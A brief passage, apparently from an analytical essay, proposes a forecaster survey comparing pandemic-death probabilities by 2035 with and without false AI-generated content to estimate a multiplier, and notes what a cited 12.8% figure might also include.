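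Until such data exist, a survey could ask forecasters to estimate the chance of a pandemic that kills a million people by 2035, first assuming that false AI content stays at its present level and then assuming that it largely disappears. The ratio of the two answers would be a direct estimate of *m*. It would still be a judgement, but it would leave out the scams, the wars with other causes and the breakdown of trust that the 12.8% may include.
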